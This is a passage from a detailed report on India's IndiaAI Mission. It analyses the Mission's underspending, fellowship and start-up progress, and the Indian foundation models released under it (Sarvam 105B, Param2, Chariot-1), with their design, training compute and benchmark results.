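MeitY's other schemes offer a rough test of this explanation. By the end of December 2025, the ministry had spent 99 per cent of the revised estimate for its general skills programme and 89 per cent of that for the research network, which has regular running costs. Two schemes that pay companies only after they meet certain conditions had spent a smaller share than the Mission's 32 per cent, with computer hardware at 29 per cent and chip design at 21 per cent. A scheme for large electronics manufacturers fits the pattern less well, since it also pays on claims but had spent 56 per cent.

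The Mission could list tens of thousands of GPUs after receiving only Rs 401 crore because private companies had invested in them. That doesn't explain why MeitY spent less than it budgeted, since it knew in 2024 that companies would supply the chips and could have asked for less in 2025-26. But it saw the companies' low prices only days before the budget. If it had planned on prices close to market rates, part of the underspending was a saving.

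Weak demand probably had the largest effect on the compute pillar. If all 33,099 GPUs that companies had committed ran for a year at the average price of Rs 115 an hour, a 40 per cent subsidy would cost about Rs 1,330 crore, and a budget of Rs 2,000 crore for the whole Mission would look reasonable. But users were reportedly running only 7,418 of them. Running that many for a year would cost the Mission about Rs 300 crore at a 40 per cent subsidy, or Rs 750 crore if it paid the full price for everyone.

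None of this explains slow progress in the pillars that don't depend on GPU use, such as skills and start-up finance.

### Fellowships and training labs

The Cabinet set no numerical targets for most of the pillars, but MeitY had supplied some by early 2026. It told the committee that the Mission would support 8,000 undergraduate engineers, 5,000 master's students and 500 doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. The Mission would also set up 570 labs and finance 1,050 start-ups.

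IndiaAI had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions, according to *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, a page published after the February summit on Vikaspedia, a government information site. That is 5 per cent of 13,500. The total was just over 200 in July 2025, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*, so the pace has improved.

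The 5 per cent figure may understate progress, because MeitY's target may count each student once for every year of their degree. MeitY planned to support 400 undergraduates and 500 master's students a year, and at that rate it would need 20 years to reach 8,000 different undergraduates. If it counts students once a year, five intakes of 400 on a four-year course make 8,000, and five intakes of 500 on a two-year course make 5,000. The last undergraduates would finish in the eighth year, which fits MeitY's statement that this pillar has funding for eight years and the rest of the Mission for five. The doctoral target doesn't follow this pattern, since 100 new researchers a year for five years make 500 without counting anyone more than once.

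If this guess is right, the Mission plans to support about 5,000 different people, and the 686 fellowships so far are 14 per cent of that number. The Mission is behind schedule either way, because MeitY's target for 2025-26 alone was 1,000 students, more than the total since the Mission began.

The awards are also concentrated geographically, with students from Tamil Nadu holding 162 of the 686, nearly a quarter. They comprise 96 undergraduates, 34 master's students and 32 doctoral researchers.

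The 570 planned labs consist of 27 that the government says are already in place and 543 more at vocational institutes and polytechnics in smaller cities. They are to teach data annotation (labelling examples from which a model can learn), data curation and applied data science. State governments and others had put forward 174 institutes by July 2025, and MeitY has since approved all 543. But veda.ng lists just 27 labs as live, fewer than 5 per cent of the total, and the other 543 only as identified. MeitY had aimed to set up 120 in 2025-26.

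MeitY told the committee that it had already met "many" of its targets for the year, but did not say which.

### Start-up finance

There is no public figure for how much of their Rs 1,942.5 crore allocation start-ups have received. The government's February 2026 reply to the Rajya Sabha gave the allocation for each pillar but not the spending, according to veda.ng. Even if IndiaAI had given start-ups all the money it had received by 9 February 2026, they would have had only 21 per cent of their allocation. The real share must be much smaller, since the same money also had to cover computing, fellowships and everything else. The Takshashila Institution concluded from the 2026 budget that pillars other than compute were getting little funding.

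The most visible result is a programme that helps Indian start-ups expand abroad, run with the Paris start-up campus Station F and the business school HEC Paris. It had ten companies in July 2025 and still had ten after the February 2026 summit, according to Construction World. MeitY aimed to support 100 deep-tech start-ups (companies working on difficult new technology) and five industry-led projects in 2025-26. Ten companies are about 1 per cent of the 1,050 it wants to finance in all. The pillar was supposed to provide risk capital, but this programme gives companies a place on a course in Paris.

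Other parts of the Mission do help start-ups, which complicates the comparison. The government may take a small stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised GPUs. At the $1.5 billion valuation reported in Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam*, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Even the lower figure is more than the reported subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore, so the public could end up with a gain on paper. But this support comes through the compute pillar as GPU hours, which start-ups can't use to pay salaries.

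MeitY already invests in start-ups through its Electronics Development Fund, which puts money into private venture funds that choose the companies. By September 2025, according to Menon, the fund had invested Rs 258 crore in these venture funds, which had invested Rs 1,336 crore in 128 companies, some of them in AI.

AI companies may also get money from the government's new Research, Development and Innovation Fund, which is meant to provide Rs 1 lakh crore (1 trillion rupees) over six years through cheap loans and some equity. The fund is almost ten times the size of the whole IndiaAI budget and could make a separate AI start-up fund less necessary. But it has also started slowly. According to the Takshashila Institution, the government cut the fund's planned 2025-26 budget from Rs 20,000 crore to Rs 3,000 crore during the year.

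### The proposed second phase

According to reports in 2025, the government wanted to double the Mission's budget. Outlook Business' *Explained* put the new total at about Rs 20,000 crore over five years, with the extra money going to more GPUs and more model developers. One of its unnamed sources said the increase would come "in blocks", and another said neither the amounts nor the dates were settled.

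Outlook Business took these quotations from Business Standard, where Das and Aryan gave a different account. They reported that AI infrastructure providers and technology companies had asked for the doubling. A senior official told the two reporters that MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. The companies stood to gain, since some of the money would pay for the use of their chips.

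There is no public sign that the Cabinet has approved a second phase of the IndiaAI Mission, and the Rs 20,000 crore figure is not official. The Cabinet did approve a second phase of the semiconductor programme in July 2026, with Rs 1.27 lakh crore, about 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's entire outlay, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The first semiconductor phase also underspent, using only 9 per cent of its budget estimate in 2024-25, so the IndiaAI Mission's underspending does not rule out a second phase.

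The need for one is less clear, because about Rs 8,550 crore of the original outlay would remain after the spending planned up to March 2027. That would cover the proposed purchase of five years of GPU time, at roughly Rs 5,000 crore, although the Cabinet might have to move money from another pillar.

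## The foundation models released so far

Most of the Mission's computing subsidy is for developers of foundation models. The government chose 12 developers, and six had released at least one model by the end of November 2026. The best documented models come from Sarvam, BharatGen and a new company, Chariot. All three report that they trained their models from scratch rather than adapting foreign ones. The models are small by the standards of the leading American companies. Training the largest, Sarvam 105B, took perhaps a seven-hundredth of the computing that a big American data centre could put into one model in 2025.

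### How the government chose the developers

The government first shortlisted 67 proposals and chose Sarvam in April 2025, according to IMPRI. On 30 May it added Soket AI, Gan AI and Gnani AI, as Rediff Money's *India Selects 3 AI Teams for Foundation Models* (2025) reported. It added eight more developers in September. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, lists them as BharatGen, Avataar, ZenteiQ, GenLoop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab.

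The government picked 20 of more than 500 proposals. Twelve are for large language models, and eight are for small models in particular fields such as healthcare. Twelve developers are building the 20 models, and some are building more than one.

When the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the three companies in May 2025, he said their goal was "to be among the best in the world in their chosen fields", according to Outlook Business' *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt*. This is the closest thing to a performance standard for the models, because the Cabinet had not set one. The goal is demanding, but a company could meet it with an excellent speech model and no general chatbot.

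### What the developers get and what the public gets back

The Mission supports developers mainly by giving them computing power. Northeast Herald's *Battle of the bots* reports that the government puts its financial and compute support for Sarvam at Rs 246.72 crore. That is Sarvam's entire GPU bill, but the subsidy reported in 2025 was Rs 98.68 crore, or 40 per cent of the bill.

Both figures could be right if the government gave 40 per cent as a grant and is investing the rest. The remaining Rs 148 crore is about $17 million, or 1.1 per cent of a company worth $1.5 billion. That fits press reports putting the government's possible stake in Sarvam at 1 to 2 per cent, but no published contract confirms the split.

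A stake of that size would give the state a small share of any profits and no control over the models, because the developers keep the intellectual property. The licence each developer chooses determines what everyone else can do with its model.

Sarvam, a private company, released its two models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying. BharatGen is much closer to the state, yet it released its main model, Param2, under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. BharatGen began under a separate programme of the Department of Science and Technology (DST), described in DST's *Launch of BharatGen*. *What Is BharatGen?* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported that IIT Bombay, a public institute, wholly owns the company that now runs it.

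An Indian start-up can build a product on Sarvam's model for free, but it would need permission to build one on BharatGen's, which public institutions made. The restriction may help BharatGen earn money from businesses, but it fits poorly with a programme meant partly to make AI cheaper for start-ups.

### Who has released what

Dashes in the table mark gaps in the official and press accounts.

| Developer | Model | Parameters (active) | Type | Languages | Licence | Release and status |
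|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 105B | 105bn (10.3bn) | Text | English, 22 Indian | Apache 2.0 | Weights released 6 March 2026 |
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 30B | 30bn (2.4bn) | Text | English, 22 Indian | Apache 2.0 | Weights released 6 March 2026 |
| BharatGen | Param2 | 17bn (2.4bn) | Text | English, 22 Indian | Non-commercial | On AIKosh since March 2026 |
| BharatGen | Patram 1.5 | 7bn | Document reading | English and Indian languages | Open weights, terms – | Announced 26 November 2026 |
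| Chariot (in Gan AI's place) | Chariot-1 | 10.7bn (4bn), 1.7bn and 745m | Text and speech | English, 10 Indian | – | Launched late November 2026 |
| ZenteiQ | Dhir 5B and 2B | 5.09bn (1.79bn) and 2bn | Text | English, 10 Indian (5B) | – | Released by November 2026 |
| Soket AI | EKA-1 | – | Foundation model | – | – | Released by November 2026 |
| Avataar | Varya | – | Video generation | – | – | Released by November 2026 |
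| Gnani AI | Speech-to-speech model | – | Speech | – | – | Shown February 2026, release still due in November |
| Fractal Analytics | – | – | – | – | – | Due within 12 to 15 months |
| Tech Mahindra | – | – | – | – | – | Due within 12 to 15 months |
| Shodh AI | – | – | – | – | – | Due within 12 to 15 months |
| GenLoop | – | – | – | – | – | Unclear |
| Intellihealth | – | – | – | – | – | Unclear |

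Several of the releases came close together. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reported two releases on 4 November. Five days later, Business Standard listed Varya, EKA-1 and the two Dhir models as released. AIKosh, the Mission's online repository, offers a compressed, 3.4-gigabyte version of Dhir 5B that runs offline. The site lists it beside an older model from Ola Krutrim (2025), an Indian company that is not one of the Mission's 12.

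Sources disagree on whether Gnani has released a model. The company unveiled one at the AI summit in Delhi on 18 February 2026, together with Sarvam and BharatGen, according to Organiser's *India launches indigenous AI with Sarvam, Gnani.ai, BharatGen* (2026), and IMPRI counts that as a launch. But in November an official told Business Standard that Gnani was still working towards a release, along with Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI. Gnani may have demonstrated its speech model without making it available, or the official may have meant another Gnani model.

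The official expected these five companies to release their models over the next 12 to 15 months, possibly as late as February 2028, almost three years after the government chose Gnani. The leading American companies release new models every few months, so a model that met its original plan could be badly out of date by then.

Neither of the official's lists included GenLoop or Intellihealth. They may be among the developers of specialised models that Vaishnaw said in July were at "various stages of development and deployment", as quoted in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission*.

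Vaishnaw's reply named only some of the 20 approved models, so it is harder to say how many exist. Counting every model the developers have published would overstate the number. BharatGen alone had 15 models on Hugging Face, including AyurParam for traditional medicine, LegalParam for law and FinanceParam for finance. AyurParam and FinanceParam each have about 3 billion parameters, the same as BharatGen's older Param-1, so they are probably Param-1 with extra training.

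BharatGen's newest model, Patram 1.5, reads scanned forms and handwritten notes as images, without first converting them to plain text, and flags fields too unclear to read, according to *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* (Faisal, 2026).

"Indus" is the name of both Sarvam's chat application, which runs on Sarvam 105B, and an older Hindi model from Tech Mahindra's Makers Lab. The lab describes the older model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, in *Indus-1.1B-IT*. Tech Mahindra still has to deliver a separate model to the Mission.

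### Starting from scratch or adapting a model

Developers use the word "sovereign" for models made in very different ways. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon v3.3, whose developers started with another developer's finished model. They added tokens in Indian scripts to its vocabulary and trained the parameters for those tokens while trying not to change the rest. They then continued training the model on a mixture of English and Indian text, and finally taught it to follow instructions and reason.

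Building on an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, because the new model keeps the English, coding and reasoning abilities that another developer paid for. But the new developer may not know what text the original was trained on, and has to accept its licence.

Sarvam released Sarvam M in May 2025, only weeks after the government had chosen the company to build a sovereign model, so it is easy to mistake for the Mission's model. Sarvam M has 23.6 billion parameters and builds on Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Sarvam trained its 30B and 105B models from scratch.

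One practical reason to start from scratch is the tokeniser, which cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that a language model processes. Developers build a tokeniser by finding the pieces that occur most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English and code, common English words become single tokens, while a word in Tamil or Odia may be split into many tokens.

A model does a fixed amount of work for each token, so a six-token word takes about six times as much computation as a one-token word. It also takes longer to process and uses more of the limited text the model can handle at once. The Evon paper calls this a "language tax". A tokeniser's "fertility" is the average number of tokens it uses per word, and lower is better.

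*The Art of Breaking Words* (2025) includes earlier models from the Indian developers Sarvam and BharatGen among those that often do poorly on Indian languages because their vocabularies favour the Latin alphabet. The paper proposes a competing tokeniser, which gives its authors a reason to stress the faults of existing ones. It also predates the models that Sarvam and BharatGen released in 2026.

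### Sarvam 105B

In 2025, Sarvam planned a 70-billion-parameter model in three versions, according to Particle.news' *IndiaAI Mission Taps Sarvam AI*. It instead released two models, one with 105 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Both are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

A language model consists of many layers. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the whole of each layer. In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a large part of the layer is split into separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router scores each expert for each token. The token goes only to the highest-scoring experts, and the layer adds up their results. The division of labour among experts emerges during training and does not match subjects a person would recognise, such as law or Tamil.

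Sarvam 105B has 128 experts in each of these layers. The router picks eight for each token, and one more expert always runs, according to Sarvam AI's model page, *sarvam-105b-fp8*. So only 10.3 billion parameters are active for each token. If Sarvam had built the planned 70-billion-parameter model without experts, each token would have needed nearly seven times as much calculation. The design doesn't save memory, because the computer has to keep all 105 billion parameters loaded.

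Routers can fail by sending almost everything to a few experts, which leaves the others untrained. Sarvam adjusted the scores during training to spread the work more evenly, as it explains in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The larger model also uses a compressed form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The compression saves memory on long texts, and the model can take in about 128,000 tokens at once.

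Sarvam trained the 105B model on 12 trillion tokens and the 30B model on 16 trillion. The training data included web pages, code, mathematics, specialised material and multilingual text. Training began with a main phase, followed by a middle phase and a phase on long texts. Sarvam tried several mixtures and chose one that favoured reasoning, facts and software.

Sarvam gives no figure for the share of Indian-language text, saying only that "a substantial portion" of the training budget went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages. The tokeniser covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, in 12 scripts. Sarvam reports that it uses fewer tokens per word than other open tokenisers, with the biggest gains in languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. A good tokeniser reduces the computation needed to process a language, but a model still needs a lot of text in that language to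 write it well. Sarvam's emphasis on ten languages suggests that the other 12 had far less text.

Natural text is scarce in many Indian languages, so developers also generate it. Nvidia, the American chip company, has produced about 2.83 trillion tokens by translating English documents into 22 Indian languages, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). That is nearly a quarter as many tokens as Sarvam used across all languages to train its 105B model, though the comparison is rough because the companies use different tokenisers.

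Nvidia's corpus suggests that Indian developers may not have a lasting advantage in language data, since a foreign company with enough GPUs can make its own. But documents translated from English mostly cover the same subjects as the originals, so a model trained on them would learn Marathi grammar better than it would learn about Maharashtra.

After this pre-training, Sarvam trained the model on example questions and good answers. The company took many of the questions from public datasets and produced the answers itself. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems in mathematics, coding, science and web search. Programs checked the results where possible, and the training made successful attempts more likely. Sarvam also wrote a specification for the model's behaviour, drawing on documents published by leading AI companies.

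Sarvam says it trained its models "from scratch". Their parameters began as random values, and the company developed its own data, training methods and tokeniser in India. However, Nvidia reports that Sarvam used more than 4,096 of its H100 chips and relied on Nvidia's training software. Some of the main techniques, including the compressed attention, came from published research by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

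Foreign models may also have contributed indirectly. Sarvam used open-source models to help filter out reinforcement-learning problems that were too easy or too hard. It also generated a lot of synthetic text for pre-training but did not name the models it used. If some were foreign, the parameters would still be Sarvam's own, but some of what they encode would have come from another company's model. This is common practice, including outside India.

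Sarvam first showed both models at the February summit and released the weights on 6 March, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*. Anyone can now compare the weights with those of other models, so the claim that Sarvam trained its models from scratch is much easier to test than it would be for a closed model.

### BharatGen's Param2

BharatGen was building models before the Mission chose it in September 2025, so the Mission can take only part of the credit for the Param series. BharatGen trained Param-1, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that works in English and Hindi, on 5 trillion tokens using Nvidia's software and 512 H100s at the Indian cloud company Yotta, according to its paper *Param 1*. BharatGen's *Param-1-7B-MoE Advancing Multilingual GenAI for India* describes a larger version with 7 billion parameters, which added 14 more Indian languages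 and was on AIKosh by January 2026.

Param2 followed in early 2026. It has 17 billion parameters divided among 64 experts, with 2.4 billion active for each token, according to BharatGen's AIKosh entry, *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026). BharatGen trained it in two phases on about 22 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Sarvam used for its 105B model. The entry lists English, Hindi and 21 other Indian languages but does not break the training text down by language.

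Param2's AIKosh entry lists "long-context understanding" of up to 4,096 tokens, but that is a short limit. It is about 3,000 English words, perhaps fewer in an Indian language, and Sarvam 105B can handle about 30 times as much. A user could not give Param2 a long court judgment or a government report in one piece. The limit also covers the model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers.

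BharatGen's *Param2-17B-A2.4B-Thinking* describes the model as pretrained from scratch and calls the release an "early post-training checkpoint", a version saved before training was complete. The released version of Param2 is therefore less finished than Sarvam's models, which were already running in the company's own products.

### Chariot-1

MeitY launched Chariot-1 in late November 2026. The largest of its three language models has 10.7 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token, according to *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026). That is 37 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for Sarvam 105B. The Chariot-1 model does more calculation per token than Sarvam 30B, which has 2.4 billion active parameters, but needs about a third of the memory. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 21 gigabytes and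 fits easily on a single H100.

The other two models have 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters. The smallest would need about 1.5 gigabytes, which is small enough for many phones. Chariot produced all three in one training run, a method it calls Nested Training. This improved speed by 62 per cent over training them separately, according to a MeitY statement carried by IANS.

The figure is plausible. Training computation grows with the number of active parameters, so training the three models separately on the same text would take computation in proportion to 4, 1.7 and 0.745, or about 6.4 in total. That is 61 per cent more than training the largest model alone, assuming that the two smaller models use all their parameters for every token. Chariot's result is consistent with the smaller models having added almost no computation to the training of the large one.

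Chariot also changed how the models handle text, using IndicShift to map 1,012 characters from 12 scripts to 350 shared letters. Most Indian scripts descend from the same ancient script and have separate characters for many of the same sounds. An ordinary tokeniser treats the Hindi and Telugu letters for "ka" as unrelated. With shared letters, related words in different languages look alike to the model, so training on one language can help with another.

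MeitY reports that IndicShift needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, and that it improves performance on Indian languages by 5 to 8 per cent for the same amount of computing. Faisal's article omits the "up to", so it presents the best case as the general result. The comparison also depends on which OpenAI tokeniser Chariot used, because newer ones handle Indian scripts much better than early ones.

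Another method, Mixture of Vocabularies, reduces the computation needed to choose the next token. A language model normally scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, which accounts for a large part of a small model's computation. Chariot divided the vocabulary into 11 groups, and the model scores only the tokens in the relevant group. Faisal reports a 38 per cent gain in training speed.

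The suite includes a text-to-speech model that, according to IANS, speaks English and ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Odia. The same design handles speech recognition. Chariot had already announced a model that transcribes people as they talk, as Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot's new speech model outperforms Google* (2026) reported in October. A company could combine the parts into a telephone assistant that listens, works out a reply and speaks it.

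Chariot-1 is less well documented than Sarvam's or BharatGen's models. MeitY says it was pre-trained from scratch in India, but neither the ministry's statement nor Faisal's article gives the number of training tokens, the share of Indian-language text or the hardware used. The ministry calls IndicShift open source but does not describe the models that way. Unless outsiders can examine the weights, they have to rely on the company and the ministry that supported it for the claim that the model was trained from scratch.

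### Is Chariot the successor to Gan AI?

Chariot almost certainly took over Gan AI's place in the Mission, which would explain why MeitY described it as one of the first four teams selected. The government had chosen those four, Sarvam, Soket, Gan AI and Gnani, by the end of May 2025. Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan founded Chariot only in 2026, according to Faisal. Bhooshan also founded Gan AI, which made personalised marketing videos, according to *Gan.ai*, a page by its investor Peak XV.

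The main evidence against this is Business Standard's list from 9 November, which still included Gan AI among the companies with models to come. The official was probably using the name from the original selection. It is less clear whether Gan AI changed its name or Bhooshan started a separate company and moved the project there. The difference would matter if the government were entitled to a share in the developer, as it may be with Sarvam.

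### Which model was India's first?

Sarvam trained its 30B and 105B models from scratch on the Mission's GPUs and released them more than eight months before Faisal presented Chariot-1 as India's first home-built foundation model under the Mission, so that claim is wrong. Chariot-1 was also not the first to cover 11 languages, because BharatGen's 7-billion-parameter model already covered 16 in January.

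Indian companies were building language models before the Mission had any GPUs to offer. Ola Krutrim released Krutrim-1 in January 2024, two months before the Cabinet approved the Mission. In October 2024, Sarvam AI (2024) called its Sarvam 1 the first language model trained from scratch with data, research and computing entirely in India. Chariot meets none of those three conditions, and whether Sarvam or Krutrim was first depends on them.

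The Mission increased the scale of India's language models but did not produce the first one. Sarvam 105B has 36 times as many parameters as Param-1 and, according to Artificial Analysis, is larger than any earlier Indian model trained from scratch.

### How much computing the training took

Developers estimate the computing for a training run with a simple rule:

**operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

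For each training token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how to change the parameters.

For Sarvam 105B, this comes to 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. By the same rule, Param2 took about 3.2 × 10²³, less than half as many. It was trained on more text but has fewer active parameters. The estimates leave out later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, and some of the computation in attention.

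An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but large training runs usually achieve only part of that speed. At 30 per cent, a reasonable assumption, Sarvam 105B would have needed about 690,000 GPU hours, or one week on 4,096 chips. At Rs 138 per GPU hour, the rate implied by Sarvam's bill, the run would have cost about Rs 9.5 crore.

Sarvam's allotment was far larger, at 17.9 million GPU hours. The main training of the 105B and 30B models together would have used only about 5 per cent of it. Some of the rest must have gone on trial runs, generating text and reinforcement learning, all of which Sarvam describes. The company also trained a 3-billion-parameter model and may have left some hours unused. The published figures don't break down the remaining hours, but they show that most of the Rs 246.72 crore paid for something other than the main training of the two models.

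The leading American companies do not publish enough figures for the same calculation, so a comparison must start from their hardware. The xAI data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025. If those GPUs ran for 100 days with the computing power and efficiency assumed for Sarvam's chips, they would do about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 700 times as many as Sarvam 105B needed. American companies have since built larger data centres, so the gap with a current frontier model is probably wider. Sarvam acknowledges that other companies train their newest models with much larger clusters and budgets.

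Even if Sarvam had put every hour of its allotment into a single run, it would have reached about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, only a twenty-seventh of the American figure. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, is a more realistic comparison. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, between four and five times as many as Sarvam 105B.

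Sarvam now wants to build a model with more than a trillion parameters, also from scratch, Kanchwala reported in July 2026 in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. The company had just raised $234 million from investors, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot*. If 100 billion parameters were active and the model trained on 12 trillion tokens, training would need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 4,096 H100s a little over two months. In terms of computing alone, the plan is therefore feasible with an allotment no bigger than the one Sarvam has already had.

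## How the models perform in tests

An unnamed official told Business Standard in November 2026 that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name the Indian models, the frontier models or any test. In April 2026, Sarvam 105B's score on a well-known independent index was 30 per cent of the best American model's. Sarvam reports much better results, particularly in Indian languages, but on tests it chose and ran itself.

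### 80 per cent of what?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The ratio of two models' scores depends heavily on the benchmark, so it isn't a reliable measure of their overall relative ability.

Sarvam AI published its 105B model's results alongside those of o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, Sarvam 105B scored 45.0 and o4-mini scored 68.1. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Sarvam 105B scored 49.5 and o4-mini scored 28.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Sarvam 105B scored 11.2 and o4-mini scored 14.3.

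The last ratio is close to the official's figure, but o4-mini was 19 months old by November 2026 and had never been OpenAI's best model. In June, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, a score of 53 per cent on the same exam. Sarvam's score of 11.2 is 21 per cent of that.

Easy tests raise the ratio of a weak model's score to a strong one's. Suppose the weak model gets 76 per cent on a multiple-choice test and the strong one gets 95 per cent. The ratio is 80 per cent, but the weak model makes almost five times as many mistakes. If each question has four options, it would have scored about 25 per cent by guessing.

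Some scores should not be divided at all. GDPval-AA sets models realistic office tasks, compares their work in pairs and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Sarvam 105B had a rating of 773 in April, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,785 later that month. The ratio is 43 per cent, but it means nothing, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Only the gap between two ratings matters:

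**expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))**

With a gap of 1,012 points, Sarvam 105B would win about three comparisons in a thousand.

### Sarvam's own comparisons

When Sarvam released the weights in March 2026, it compared the larger model with three open-weight models of roughly similar size, released between July and September 2025. In a second table, Sarvam compared the same model with April to June 2025 versions of o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which it described as "previous-generation" models.

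That is a reasonable way to assess Sarvam's engineers, given the difference in training budgets, but a customer choosing a model in March 2026 would have wanted to see current models included. Sarvam had access to at least one, because it used Google's Gemini 3 as the judge in its Indian-language test.

| Test | Task | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
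| MMLU Pro | Multiple-choice academic questions | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2025 | School mathematics competition | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short programming problems | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Tau2 | Customer service with software tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

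Judging by these figures, Sarvam 105B is a competent model for its size. It beat GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 of the 14 tests in Sarvam's table. It lost to gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, on most of them, though often by only a point or two. The model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, includes a writing test missing from the launch post. Sarvam 105B scored lowest of the four models on that test, with 80.5 against 86.5 for gpt-oss-120B.

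Sarvam compared its 30B model with newer rivals, including GLM-4.7-Flash from January 2026, and the results were weaker. On GPQA Diamond, the 30B model scored 66.5 and beat only one of five other reasoning models. On Tau2, it came last with 45.7, while GLM-4.7-Flash scored 79.5. It did better on short programming problems, scoring 70.0 to GLM-4.7-Flash's 64.0. The text of the launch post mistakenly gives the 30B model's score on the AIME mathematics test as 88.3, which is the 105B model's score. The table in the post gives 80.0.

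### An independent score of 18

Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks on every model under the same conditions and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. On 2 April 2026, it gave Sarvam 105B a score of 18 and Sarvam 30B a score of 12. The table compares them with other models that Artificial Analysis scored that month.

| Model | Type | Index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, American | 60 |
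| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed, American | 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight, Chinese, much larger | 54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open-weight, about 100bn parameters | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Open-weight, about 100bn | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open-weight, about 100bn | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | Open-weight, about 100bn | 22 |
| **Sarvam 105B** | Open-weight, about 100bn | **18** |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight, about 30bn | 42 |
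| GLM-4.7-Flash | Open-weight, about 30bn | 30 |
| Nemotron Cascade 2 | Open-weight, about 30bn | 28 |
| Qwen3 30B A3B 2507 | Open-weight, about 30bn | 22 |
| **Sarvam 30B** | Open-weight, about 30bn | **12** |

The top scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Sarvam 105B scored 18, which is 30 per cent of GPT-5.5's 60 and 55 per cent of the score of gpt-oss-120B, a model of about the same size. These ratios depend on which benchmarks the index includes, but they are a better basis for the official's comparison than any single test.

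GLM-4.5-Air scored below Sarvam 105B on almost every test in Sarvam's own table, but here it is five points ahead. Both sets of results could be accurate, because they cover different tasks. Sarvam's table includes many tests in subjects the company used for reinforcement learning, such as mathematics and programming. Any developer's training text can also include well-known benchmark questions, which would raise scores without making the model more useful.

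Sarvam's models did worst at difficult tasks that involve using a computer's command line. On TerminalBench Hard, the 105B model scored 1.5 per cent and the 30B model 2.3 per cent, against 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air. The scores are consistent with 132 attempts per model, which would mean two successes for the 105B model and three for the 30B. The difference between the two Sarvam models is therefore probably luck, but the gap to GLM-4.5-Air is too large for luck to explain.

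They also made up a lot of answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when a model declines to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, Sarvam 105B scored −60. This means its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by 60 in every 100 questions, so it got at most 20 right. The 30B model scored −72, which allows at most 14. A model that declined to answer instead of guessing would be safer for a public helpline, even if it got no more questions right.

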